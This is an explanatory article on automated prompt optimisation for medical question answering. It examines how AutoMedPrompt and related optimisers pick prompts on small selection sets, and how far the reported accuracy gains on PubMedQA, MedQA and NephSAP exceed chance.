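# Automated prompt optimisation for medical question answering, and how choosing the best result overstates reliability

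## Medical question sets, prompts and data splits

Automated prompt optimisation is a way of improving a language model's answers without changing the model. A language model is a program that continues a text. The text it continues is called the prompt, and contains instructions, perhaps a few examples, and the user's question. People usually write the instructions by hand and adjust them by trial and error. A prompt optimiser automates the adjustment by writing many versions of the prompt (candidate prompts), scoring them on questions with known answers, and returning one.

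Medicine suits automated prompt optimisation, in principle, because licensing exams and journal abstracts supply thousands of questions with answer keys. *AutoMedPrompt* (Wu, Koo and colleagues, 2025) optimised prompts for three such question sets and reported gains on all of them. But a program that keeps the highest of many scores tends to keep a lucky one (the winner's curse), so the winning score tends to overstate how well the prompt will do later. The size of the overstatement depends on what the questions look like, how a prompt affects a model, and how much accuracy varies by chance.

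### System prompts and repeated runs

Most chat models receive a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever built the application, followed by the user's message. AutoMedPrompt rewrites only the system prompt. Its starting prompt was "You are a helpful, creative, and smart assistant", which one round of rewriting turned into an instruction to give concise, evidence-based and statistically informed answers to yes/no/maybe questions.

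Wording matters because the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. That text includes the system prompt, so changing the prompt shifts every later probability, including the probability of "B" rather than "C".

Changing the prompt can shift accuracy substantially. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, keeping the system prompt fixed and varying the rest. The model scored 47.6% when asked directly, 41.9% when told to reason step by step, and 35.7% when three worked examples came before the question. The instruction to reason step by step turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, for a net drop of 5.7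 points.

Part of such a gap may have nothing to do with medical knowledge, because a prompt can raise the score just by making answers easier for a script to read. In this study, any response from which the script could not extract a letter counted as wrong. Responses also stopped at 256 tokens, so some of the step-by-step ones may have been cut off before giving an answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan skipped the written answer and took whichever of the four letters had the highest probability, the same model scored 51.8%, better than under any prompt. Larger models have the problem too. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when instructed to give a short answer, and they had to build a more forgiving grader.

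In *Adversarial Databases Improve Success in Retrieval-based Large Language Models*, Wu, Koo and colleagues (2024) inserted Bible passages before nephrology questions, expecting no benefit. The accuracy of one open model, Mixtral 8x7B, rose from 40.2% to 54.6%, about as much as it did with a real clinical reference work. Random words raised accuracy as much as the Bible passages did. In Llama 3 8B, the Bible passages lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 51.7%, and random words lowered it to 40.4%. These are averages of four runs with standard errors of about half a point or less, so variation between runs does not explain the changes. Wu and colleagues suspect that the added text shifts the model's attention to parts of the question, but they illustrated this shift in a different and much smaller model, so the cause remains a guess. In prompt optimisation, a prompt's score can therefore rise for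 reasons unrelated to how sensible its wording seems.

The same prompt can also give different answers on different runs. The probabilities do not fix the next token. The software usually draws it at random, in proportion to them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

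$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model at temperature 1 assigns a probability of 60% to "C" and 40% to "D". At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the output is the same every time.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same medical exam questions ten times. At temperature 0.7, one medically trained model with 8 billion parameters chose the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 60% of the questions. Its accuracy averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points between runs, because changes in individual answers mostly cancel out over 1,273 questions. On a set of 50 questions they would cancel out less, and the standard deviation would be about 3.5 points.

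Larger models answer much more consistently. On a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B gave consistent answers to 94% of questions even at temperature 1. This is encouraging for AutoMedPrompt, which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but the comparison probably makes it look slightly more consistent than it is. Pinhanez and colleagues asked for the letter first and usually cut the response off after three tokens, whereas a model that writes a paragraph of reasoning first makes hundreds of random draws before choosing its letter.

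### The three question sets

**MedQA** is the best known of the three. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected questions from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. Jin and colleagues randomly removed one wrong option from each English question, leaving four, so random guessing scores 25%. Most questions describe a patient in detail. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days after unprotected sex on a trip abroad, and his urine contains white blood cells but the culture grows nothing. The options for the most likely cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the answer is chlamydia.

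In 2020 the best system Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of MedQA's English test questions right. The average across the models in Medmarks is now 78.4%, and Warner and colleagues regard the older medical question sets as mostly saturated, meaning that leading models have little left to gain on them. The improvements a prompt optimiser can still find on MedQA are therefore often small, and small improvements are the hardest to tell from noise.

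**PubMedQA** (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests comprehension of medical research. Its questions are the titles of medical articles, and each must be answered yes, no or maybe from the article's abstract with the conclusion removed. One question is "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The abstract reports this irregular heartbeat in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not, so the answer is yes. A "yes" means only that this paper's results point that way, even if the medical question remains unsettled.

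Two medical trainees labelled 1,000 of these questions, one with the conclusion in view and one without, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The labels were 55.2% yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe, so a program that always answers "yes" scores 55.2%, well above the one in three expected from random guessing. The trainee who worked without the conclusions scored 78.0% on the test half, and later papers quote this one person's score as "human performance".

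**NephSAP**, the specialist set, contains 858 multiple-choice questions from the Nephrology Self-Assessment Program, a course that kidney specialists use to keep up to date. Wu, Koo and colleagues (2023) assembled it for *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Large Language Models, GPT-4 and Claude 2*, using questions from 2016 to 2023. They left out questions with complex tables, which the models of the time could not interpret. The number of options varies, and random guessing would score 23.8%. A typical question asks which drug could treat osteoporosis in a man with severe lung disease, vascular disease and a spinal fracture that no injury explains. The options include denosumab, romosozumab and teriparatide, which is the answer in the key.

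GPT-4 scored 73.3% on NephSAP in 2023, close to the 75% pass mark for doctors, while four small open models did about as well as guessing or worse. The comparison with the pass mark is loose because human candidates get two attempts at each question.

### Training, selection and held-out test questions

An optimiser needs questions for three different jobs, and a sound experiment keeps them apart.

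The optimiser uses the training set to write prompts. It can use these questions any number of times, writing new instructions based on the model's mistakes. The model also answers the questions in the selection set, also called the development or validation set, using each candidate prompt, and the optimiser keeps the prompt with the best score. The held-out test set serves only to measure the chosen prompt after selection ends.

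The last rule is easy to break without noticing. If a researcher checks the test score, dislikes it, changes a setting and tries again, the test questions become a second selection set because they now influence the choice. This doesn't change the data files, so a reader has to rely on the paper's account of what its authors did.

For AutoMedPrompt, Wu and colleagues divided the three sets as follows.

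| Question set | Training questions | Selection set | Held-out test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | about 10,200 | 50, drawn from the training questions | 1,273 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 50, drawn from the training questions | 500 |
| NephSAP | 308 | 50 | 500 |

The selection sets are tiny. For MedQA this was a choice, because Jin and colleagues had published the dataset with 1,272 development questions that could have been used for selection. Scoring each candidate prompt on only 50 questions takes far less computation, which matters because an optimiser scores many candidates. Wu and colleagues themselves thought it "highly likely" that 50 random questions fail to represent the whole set.

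### How far an accuracy moves by chance

The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between a score on $n$ questions and the score the same prompt would get on an endless supply of similar ones. For an accuracy $p$, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a prompt that scores 75%, the standard error on 50 questions is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 50} \approx 0.061$, or about 6 percentage points. It falls to about 2 points on 500 questions and 1.2 on MedQA's 1,273. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so using ten times as many reduces it by a factor of only about three.

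A common rule of thumb is that the true value lies within about two standard errors of the measured score 95% of the time. With 50 questions, that gives an interval of roughly 63% to 87%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed by simulation that these intervals are too narrow for small question sets. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is shifted towards 50%. For 38 correct answers out of 50, it runs from about 63% to 86%, which is a modest correction and still a very wide interval.

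Miller splits the noise in a model's score into two parts, one from which questions happened to be in the set and one from randomness in the model's answers. Asking each question several times and averaging reduces only the second part. For a 70-billion-parameter model whose answers vary little between runs, the first part dominates, so repeated runs on the same 50 questions would agree closely but could all be wrong by the same 6 points.

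Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers a question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always misses one it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. The total noise in a single run stays the same, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated runs on the same questions cannot reduce it.

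Comparing two prompts on the same questions is less noisy than these figures suggest, because both prompts tend to fail on the hard questions and that shared variation cancels out. But 50 questions are still too few for a reliable comparison. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's data, direct questioning beat step-by-step reasoning by 5.7 points over 4,183 questions, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A rough calculation from their counts suggests that on a random 50 of those questions, the worse prompt would come out ahead about one time in five. Miller calculates that detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time takes nearly 1,000 questions, under assumptions he thinks reasonable for a typical benchmark. Of the three test sets in the table, only MedQA's is that large. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for such comparisons, adds that with sampling switched on, two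 runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

### Three places to choose a "best"

The word "best" in a paper on prompt optimisation can refer to any of three choices. First, an optimiser chooses among candidate prompts by their selection scores, producing one fixed prompt that anyone can use on new questions. Second, a researcher may repeat the whole search with other random seeds or settings and report the top run, but someone who runs the search once should expect a result nearer the average. Third, a system may use a fixed prompt to generate several responses to each question and choose one. If it uses the answer key to choose (oracle best-of-n), users cannot do the same because they do not have the answers to their questions.

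One experiment can select the best prompt, the best run and, using an oracle, the best response to each question. Each selection raises the reported score, but they need different remedies. Testing on fresh questions shows when a prompt scored well by luck, and does the same for a run if the researcher chose it before seeing the test scores. Fresh questions don't correct for oracle selection among responses, because the oracle uses the test set's answer key to choose them.

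## How automated search chooses a prompt

How far a reader can trust a prompt optimiser's final score depends mostly on how the program chooses among candidate prompts, though papers on optimisers focus on how it writes them. AutoMedPrompt uses about the simplest method possible, keeping one prompt at a time and replacing it whenever a rewrite scores higher.

### One round of AutoMedPrompt

Llama 3 70B answers the medical questions. GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, commercial models from OpenAI, criticise the answers and rewrite Llama 3's system prompt. A round has four steps:

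1. Llama 3 answers a batch of training questions using the current system prompt.
2. The OpenAI model compares the answers with the answer key and writes a criticism.
3. It then reads the system prompt, the answers and the criticism together, and writes advice on how the system prompt should change. This advice is the textual gradient.
4. Using the advice, it writes a new system prompt.

Wu and colleagues give an example of one round. The question, in PubMedQA's yes/no/maybe format, was whether the anatomy of the aortic arch (the bend in the body's largest artery, just above the heart) affects the severity of an aortic injury. Llama 3, still using the "helpful, creative, and smart assistant" prompt, answered yes. The criticism was that this answer, though correct, could use "a more comprehensive explanation". The advice on the system prompt then covered medical framing, clarity and conciseness,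 statistical awareness, explicitness, and adapting to context. The result was the concise, evidence-based prompt described earlier, which also specifies answers "without unnecessary details".

Llama 3 had already got this question right, so there was no mistake to learn from. The criticism also called for a longer explanation, but the new prompt calls for a shorter one. PubMedQA scores only the yes, no or maybe, so the length of the explanation has no obvious effect on the score. Nobody could tell from the criticism whether the new prompt is better, so someone has to score it.

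The software behind these steps is TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, modelled on the way programs train neural networks. (They published a later version in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (2025).) A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its gradient shows how the error would change if each of them moved slightly, and the training program works it out backwards from the error, one layer at a time. TextGrad also works backwards, from the criticism of an answer to the prompt that produced it. In AutoMedPrompt's notation, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the criticism, the step from answer to prompt is

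$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \text{Prompt}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\left(\text{Prompt},\ \text{Response},\ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \text{Response}}\right).$$

The notation is borrowed from calculus, but every symbol stands for text. The right-hand side is a request to a language model, roughly "Here is a prompt, the response, and what was wrong with the response. Explain how to improve the prompt." For several questions, TextGrad joins the feedback into one long text, where calculus would add up the gradients. Its standard instructions tell the critic not to write a new prompt, and tell the rewriting model that the feedback may be noisy. They also ask for no feedback when a response is already accurate, which makes the aortic example a little odd.

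A small enough step against a numerical gradient reliably lowers the error on the batch used to compute it, but written advice has no step size and no such guarantee. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found experimentally that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain how these methods behave. A rewrite can make the prompt worse, so most optimisers test it before adopting it. Melcer and colleagues call this "validated" selection, and they call adopting every rewrite automatically "naive" selection.

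### The rule for accepting a new prompt

Wu and colleagues found that textual gradients often led to prompts that did no better than the old one, or did worse. AutoMedPrompt therefore tries out each new prompt on the 50 selection questions. It adopts a rewrite $p'$ only if

$$a(p') > a(p_{\text{best}}),$$

where $a$ is a prompt's accuracy on those 50 questions and $p_{\text{best}}$ is the highest-scoring prompt so far.

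If the new prompt fails the test, the program goes back to the old one and tries another batch of training questions. It stops after $n$ rounds in a row without an improvement.

This rule ensures only that each update raises the number of right answers on 50 particular questions. Wu and colleagues claim too much when they say it ensures that every update directly improves Llama 3's medical question answering. One extra right answer is enough to satisfy the rule, but it raises the score by only 2 percentage points, while the standard error of a score on 50 questions is about 6 points.

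The rule can also reject a real improvement. Suppose a prompt with a long-run accuracy of 75% happens to get 41 of the 50 questions right. A later prompt with a long-run accuracy of 78% must then get at least 42 right, which would happen only about one time in five if the two scores were independent. The real odds are probably somewhat better, because both prompts answer the same questions and an easy set would help both. But one lucky score raises the score that every later candidate must beat, and the search ends after a few failures in a row.

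How much luck can affect the result depends on how many candidates the program scored, but Wu and colleagues don't report that number, $n$ or the batch size. They say the search settled before it had used all the training data, which might suggest a short search, but MedQA has about 10,200 training questions, so the number of candidates could still fall anywhere in a very wide range. They also don't say whether they removed the 50 selection questions for MedQA and PubMedQA from the training questions. If they didn't, the critic could have seen some of the questions used to choose the prompt. For NephSAP, the two sets are clearly separate.

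Whether a response counts as correct depends on a short script. For the multiple-choice sets, the script takes the first capital letter from A to E that stands alone in Llama 3's response. A response that opened with "A 23-year-old woman..." would therefore count as choosing option A. Wu and colleagues say they also checked the extraction manually, though it's hard to see how anyone could do that for every candidate prompt during an automatic search. As with MedGemma, a prompt could score higher just by making the letter easier to find.

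In TextGrad's own experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer questions and GPT-4o criticise its answers. They used three training questions per round for 12 rounds, so the search made only 36 draws from the training set and produced at most 12 new prompts. The selection sets had 100 questions for two of the tasks and 300 for the third, which used school maths problems. On the maths problems, the search began with an instruction to think step by step and ended with a prompt that also told the model to restate the problem, explain each calculation and check its work. Accuracy on 1,319 test questions rose from 72.9% to 81.1%, a gain well beyond chance.

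In those experiments, TextGrad replaced the prompt only if the selection score was better than in the previous iteration. This is equivalent to AutoMedPrompt's rule if the program discards a rejected prompt's score along with the prompt. AutoMedPrompt may have scored a similar number of candidates, since it runs on the same software. Its selection set was at most half the size of TextGrad's smallest.

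### Carrying several prompts forward

If a search keeps only one prompt at a time, every later candidate is a revision of the first accepted rewrite, even if that rewrite doesn't lead to better prompts. ProTeGi, the optimiser that introduced the gradient analogy for prompts, avoids this with a beam search, keeping four prompts at each step. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, tested it on four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and attempts to make a chatbot break its rules.

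For each prompt in the beam, ProTeGi runs 64 training examples and collects the errors. For each group of four errors, a language model writes four different explanations of what in the prompt might have caused them. It edits the prompt once for each explanation, then paraphrases each edited version twice to add variety. Testing all the resulting prompts would cost too much, so the program randomly picks eight of the new prompts from each parent. Four parents give up to 32 candidates per step. The search began from a single prompt and ran for six steps, so there were at most about 170 candidates.

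Scoring 32 candidates on a whole training set at every step would be expensive, and much of the effort would go on prompts that are plainly bad. ProTeGi treats this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best ones in as few pulls as possible. Here each candidate prompt is a machine, and a pull means trying the prompt on a randomly chosen example. One of the strategies Pryzant and colleagues considered, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", always tries next the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

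$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}},$$

where $Q_t(p)$ is the prompt's average score so far, $N_t(p)$ is the number of examples it has had, $t$ counts the pulls, and $c$ sets how much the program favours prompts it knows little about. Take $c = 1$ and two prompts after 50 pulls. One has averaged 0.75 over 40 examples and the other 0.70 over 10. Their values are about 1.06 and 1.33, so the program tries the second prompt next, even though its average is lower, because 10 examples say little about it.

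Another strategy, successive rejects, scores all the surviving candidates on some examples, drops the worst, and repeats with more examples for those that remain. Both methods test the leading candidates more than the rest. This offers some protection against luck, because a mediocre prompt that starts well will tend to see its average fall with more testing. The protection is limited, since the total budget was only 12 to 50 evaluations per candidate. Pryzant and colleagues found that all the methods they compared did worse as the budget shrank, and attributed this to noisier scores.

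The algorithm ends by returning the prompt in the final beam with the best estimated score. For the published results, however, Pryzant and colleagues tested the prompts in the final beam on 150 test examples and reported the highest F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. Because they chose the best of up to four prompts using the test set itself, someone who ran ProTeGi and used the prompt it returned should expect a slightly lower score.

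This also complicates their evidence that a beam helps. Beam search scored 0.85, 0.67 and 0.88 on three tasks. A greedy search, which always builds on the single best prompt, scored 0.82, 0.63 and 0.85. These gaps are small for 150 test examples, even averaged over three trials. If the greedy search ended with only one prompt, as the name suggests, beam search had four chances at a high test score instead of one.

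### Prompts that win on some questions

GEPA, short for "Genetic-Pareto", keeps a larger and more varied collection of prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that a search that always builds on the best prompt finds one decent strategy and then uses all its remaining attempts to refine it. GEPA therefore also builds on prompts that do poorly overall but correctly answer some questions that the others miss.

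Suppose three prompts have each answered the same four selection questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | right | right | right | wrong |
| Prompt B | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Prompt C | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

A greedy search would always build on A. GEPA first finds which prompts have the top score on each question. It then removes B, because A does at least as well on every question and better on question 3. C has the lowest total but stays, because it is the only prompt that gets question 4 right. GEPA then picks the next parent at random, weighted by how many questions each remaining prompt has the top score on, so A has a three in four chance of being picked and C has a one in four chance.

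The program then runs the parent prompt on three training questions. A language model reads the prompt, the reasoning, the answers and any written feedback from the scoring program, then writes a new version of the prompt. GEPA's standard instructions tell this model to look for "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task and include it in the prompt. On a medical exam, this could put facts from the training questions into the system prompt, which is useful if the same facts come up again.

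The new prompt first has to beat its parent on the same three training questions. This filter takes little compute but is very rough. If parent and child each had a 75% chance of getting any question right, and their answers were independent, the child would still pass about 31% of the time. It would pass less often if the model tended to repeat its answers. A child that passes joins the pool and is scored on the whole selection set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set. The per-question wins affect only which prompts get rewritten.

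The selection sets in these experiments ranged from 45 questions for a maths competition to 300 for three of the other tasks, and scoring candidates on them used most of the computing budget. Sometimes only a few prompts get this far. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA with selection sets of 100 questions and counted nine full evaluations in a run on questions about Wikipedia articles and three in a run on maths problems. The version in DSPy, a popular open-source toolkit for building systems with language models, has light, medium and heavy settings that budget for 6, 12 or 18 candidates, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*. If the user supplies no selection set, this version uses the training questions both to revise the prompts and to choose among them.

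To test whether the varied pool helped, Agrawal and colleagues changed only how GEPA chooses the parent. Across four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, average test scores rose by 12.4 points with GEPA's own method, 6.1 with greedy choice and 5.1 with a beam of four. GEPA's method came first on every task. One of its leads over greedy choice, 4 points on 300 questions, could easily be chance, but the overall pattern is less likely to be. On a test of following unusual formatting rules, greedy choice produced a prompt that scored 30.4%, below the starting prompt's 36.9%. The beam did slightly worse than greedy choice in these experiments and slightly better in ProTeGi's, so I would not rely much on either comparison.

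### Choosing from a fixed menu

MIPROv2 is DSPy's version of MIPRO, which *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduced for systems that chain several prompts together. It also works on a single prompt. MIPROv2 writes candidate instructions first and searches afterwards, choosing worked examples as well as instructions.

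The program gets its examples by running the model on training questions and keeping the attempts that scored well, including the reasoning. It groups these into sets. A language model reads a summary of the dataset, a description of the system and some of the successful attempts, then writes several possible instructions. The search can combine any of these instructions with any set of examples, but it cannot add new ones or improve their wording.

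Even so, there are a lot of combinations. When Agrawal and colleagues compared MIPROv2 with GEPA, they ran MIPROv2 on its heavy setting, with 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. For a single prompt, that makes 324 combinations, and trying each of them on 300 questions would take 97,200 runs. MIPROv2 used between 2,270 and 6,926 runs per task, even though most of the systems had more than one prompt.

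The program saves this effort through Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate which untried combinations are likely to score well. The method, a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, splits past trials into better and worse ones and favours ingredients that appear more often among the better ones. If instruction 7 keeps appearing in good trials, the program will try it with other examples. Each trial uses only a small random batch of questions, 35 by default in DSPy. Every five trials, the program takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the full selection set. At the end, it returns the combination with the highest score on the full set.

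A combination that did well on a few easy batches must also score well on a larger set before it can be chosen. This removes only part of the luck, because in the original design the batches come from the same questions as the full evaluation, so lucky answers may count again. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used the training set for both and also took the worked examples from it. DSPy lets users provide a separate selection set, and its light, medium and heavy settings use at most 100, 300 and 1,000 questions from it.

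### Keeping the highest score

The table compares the five optimisers, using the settings from the experiments above where these differ from the defaults.

| Optimiser | Who proposes prompts | Feedback used | Candidates scored for selection | What decides the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMedPrompt | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini | Written criticism of answers, compared with the key | Number not reported; 50 questions each | Highest accuracy on the selection set |
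| TextGrad | GPT-4o | Written criticism of answers | At most 12 new prompts; 100 or 300 questions each | Highest selection score, by accepting only improvements |
| ProTeGi | GPT-3.5 | Written explanations of errors | About 170 at most; a budget of 12 to 50 evaluations per candidate | Best estimated score in the final beam (published results use the best test score) |
| MIPROv2 | A language model writes instructions in advance; examples come from successful attempts | Scores only, once the search begins | Many on small batches; by default, one full evaluation every five trials | Highest score among fully evaluated combinations |
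| GEPA | A language model that reads the full record of each attempt | Reasoning, scores and written feedback on three training questions | 3 and 9 in two runs by Giummarra and colleagues; 100 questions each | Highest average on the selection set |

The writing methods have little in common. MIPROv2 doesn't even revise its instructions once the search is under way. But the last column is nearly the same all the way down. If $C$ is the collection of candidates that reach the final comparison and $S$ is the selection set, then each program returns, at least approximately,

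$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p \in C}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y) \in S} \text{score}(p; x, y),$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ is its answer in the key, and "arg max" means the candidate for which the average is highest. ProTeGi departs from this slightly, because its candidates answer different random samples of questions and its tasks use F1. Newer programs follow the same principle. SkillOpt, which Giummarra and colleagues tested alongside GEPA, edits a document of advice that the model reads before each task, and accepts an edit only if the selection score beats the best so far. It compared 20 edited versions in this way in each of two runs, on selection sets of 50 and 100 questions.

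Users want the prompt with the highest accuracy on future questions. The programs can't measure that, so they use the average on $S$ instead. AutoMedPrompt, TextGrad and GEPA also include the starting prompt in the comparison, so the measured gain on the selection set can't be negative. It can be zero, as when GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in one of Giummarra and colleagues' runs. Even if every rewrite were a paraphrase with no effect on long-run accuracy, some would probably get a few more of the 50 questions right by chance, and the search would return one of those as an improvement.

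## What AutoMedPrompt's results show

Wu and colleagues report AutoMedPrompt's accuracy on held-out test sets of at least 500 questions, separate from the 50 questions they used to choose the prompt. A prompt that scored well on those 50 by luck has no such advantage on new questions, so choosing among candidates does not by itself inflate the reported figures.

Wu and colleagues also tried three ordinary ways of prompting the same model, Llama 3. Zero-shot prompting gives the model a question without worked examples. Few-shot prompting adds some randomly chosen questions with their answers. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to reason before it answers, and for this they used a template from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to work that way.

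| Llama 3 70B, accuracy in % | PubMedQA (500 questions) | MedQA (1,273 questions) | NephSAP (500 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 71.6 | 75.2 | 61.6 |
| Few-shot | 76.0 | 75.4 | 58.8 |
| Chain-of-thought | 71.4 | 76.4 | 48.0 |
| AutoMedPrompt | 82.6 | 77.7 | 63.8 |
| Gain over zero-shot, in points | 11.0 (55 questions) | 2.5 (32 questions) | 2.2 (11 questions) |
| Rough 95% interval for the gain | 5.8 to 16.2 | −0.8 to 5.8 | −3.8 to 8.2 |

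The intervals are calculated from the paper's published percentages using the standard error formula and do not appear in the paper. The calculation assumes the two scores are independent, which probably makes the intervals too wide.

AutoMedPrompt has the highest score in every column, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which prompt it is compared with. On NephSAP it beats chain-of-thought by 15.8 points, mostly because the chain-of-thought template, borrowed from DeepSeek, did badly there. Llama 3 had no training in the DeepSeek format, and in one sample response it recommended two drugs for a question that allows one answer. AutoMedPrompt beats the best of the ordinary prompts by 6.6 points on PubMedQA, 1.3 on MedQA and 2.2 on NephSAP.

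### Chance and the three gains

Both prompts answered the same test questions, so a paired test would be more precise than the intervals in the table. The usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores every question that both prompts got right or both got wrong. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the new prompt got right, and $c$ the number that only the old one did. If the prompts were equally good, each of these $b + c$ questions would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and

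$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time.

Pairing can make the confidence interval much narrower. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), a model called Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered the same 500 PubMedQA questions, and their scores differed by one question. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to 2.6 percentage points, about half as wide as if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

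Wu and colleagues report percentages but not $b$ and $c$, though the percentages limit how large each can be. On PubMedQA, Llama 3 missed 142 questions with the zero-shot prompt and 87 with the optimised one, so $b$ can't exceed 142 and $c$ can't exceed 87. Even if both were at their limits, $z$ would be $55/\sqrt{229}$, or about 3.6. The 11-point gain is therefore far outside sampling error, however the individual answers changed. The lead over few-shot prompting is also outside sampling error, but by a smaller margin, with a $z$ of at least 2.3.

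On MedQA, whether the gain passes the test depends on how many questions switched between right and wrong. A net gain of 32 would pass if no more than about 250 of the 1,273 questions (20%) switched. When Sadanandan and Behzadan told MedGemma 4B to reason step by step, 30% of its answers switched. Llama 3 70B is much larger and its answers probably switch less often, so the MedQA gain may well be real. Anyone with the individual answers could check this quickly.

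The evidence for a gain on NephSAP is much weaker. A net gain of 11 questions would be statistically significant in a paired test only if about 30 or fewer of the 500 answers had switched between right and wrong. That seems unlikely for a model that misses more than a third of the questions, and the chain-of-thought template must have switched at least 68. Even when MedQA and NephSAP are pooled, the combined gain of 43 questions in 1,773 can't be distinguished from noise without a paired test.

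The optimised NephSAP prompt tells Llama 3 to consider differential diagnoses (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) and to address counterarguments. The PubMedQA prompt tells it to give concise, evidence-based answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that success on each question set requires the kind of reasoning its prompt describes. But the NephSAP gain may not be real. Even for PubMedQA, they did not test which parts of the prompt helped, and the same group had earlier raised another model's nephrology score by adding random words.

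### One result from each search

The intervals apply to one particular prompt, but anyone using AutoMedPrompt on another hospital's questions needs to know how well the whole procedure works. Running it again would produce a different prompt, because the training batches, the critic's advice and the 50 randomly chosen selection questions would all change. The paper reports one optimised score for each question set and no repeated searches. It gives strong evidence that the PubMedQA prompt beats the starting prompt, but almost none about how much a second search would gain.

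The few-shot score has a similar problem, since it depends on which worked examples were drawn at random. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), which introduced a medical version of the older Llama 2, reports that plain Llama 2 70B averaged 72.8% on PubMedQA with five worked examples, with a spread of 7.3 points. If Llama 3 is nearly as sensitive, another draw could have closed the 6.6-point gap to AutoMedPrompt or doubled it.

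Wu and colleagues also don't say how many searches or settings they tried before the ones they report, whether they looked at test scores along the way, or whether GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini wrote the feedback behind each result. They must have done some earlier runs, because they added the acceptance rule after seeing rewrites fail. If test scores influenced any of these decisions, the test questions became partly a selection set. Nothing in the paper suggests this happened, and the PubMedQA gain is probably too large for it to matter much, but it would matter far more for a gain of two points.

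Wu and colleagues worry that their selection set, which is small and probably unrepresentative, may stop the search before it reaches the best prompt. They are right to worry, but this problem makes the search worse at choosing a prompt without biasing the test score. With a larger selection set, the search might have found a better prompt and the reported accuracies might have been higher. The paper doesn't give the winning prompts' scores on the 50 selection questions, so nobody can calculate how much the gain on those questions overstates the gain on the test set.

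### The zero-shot baseline

The size of a gain also depends on its starting point, and other groups have tested the same family of models without optimising the prompt. *Med42-v2* (Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B scored 71.8% on PubMedQA with no worked examples, almost the same as the 71.6% in the AutoMedPrompt paper. On MedQA, however, the model scored 78.9%, which is 3.7 points above Wu and colleagues' zero-shot score and 1.2 points above their optimised one.

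The most likely reason is the scoring method. Christophe and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers, so it could not lose marks for failing to state its choice clearly. Wu and colleagues used a script to search the written response for a letter. Two of the three zero-shot responses they print as examples, one from MedQA and one from NephSAP, never name an option, though the printed versions may have been shortened. Some of the small gain on MedQA could therefore come from a prompt that gets Llama 3 to state its choice. That would still be useful to someone building an application, but it wouldn't mean that the model had become better at medicine.

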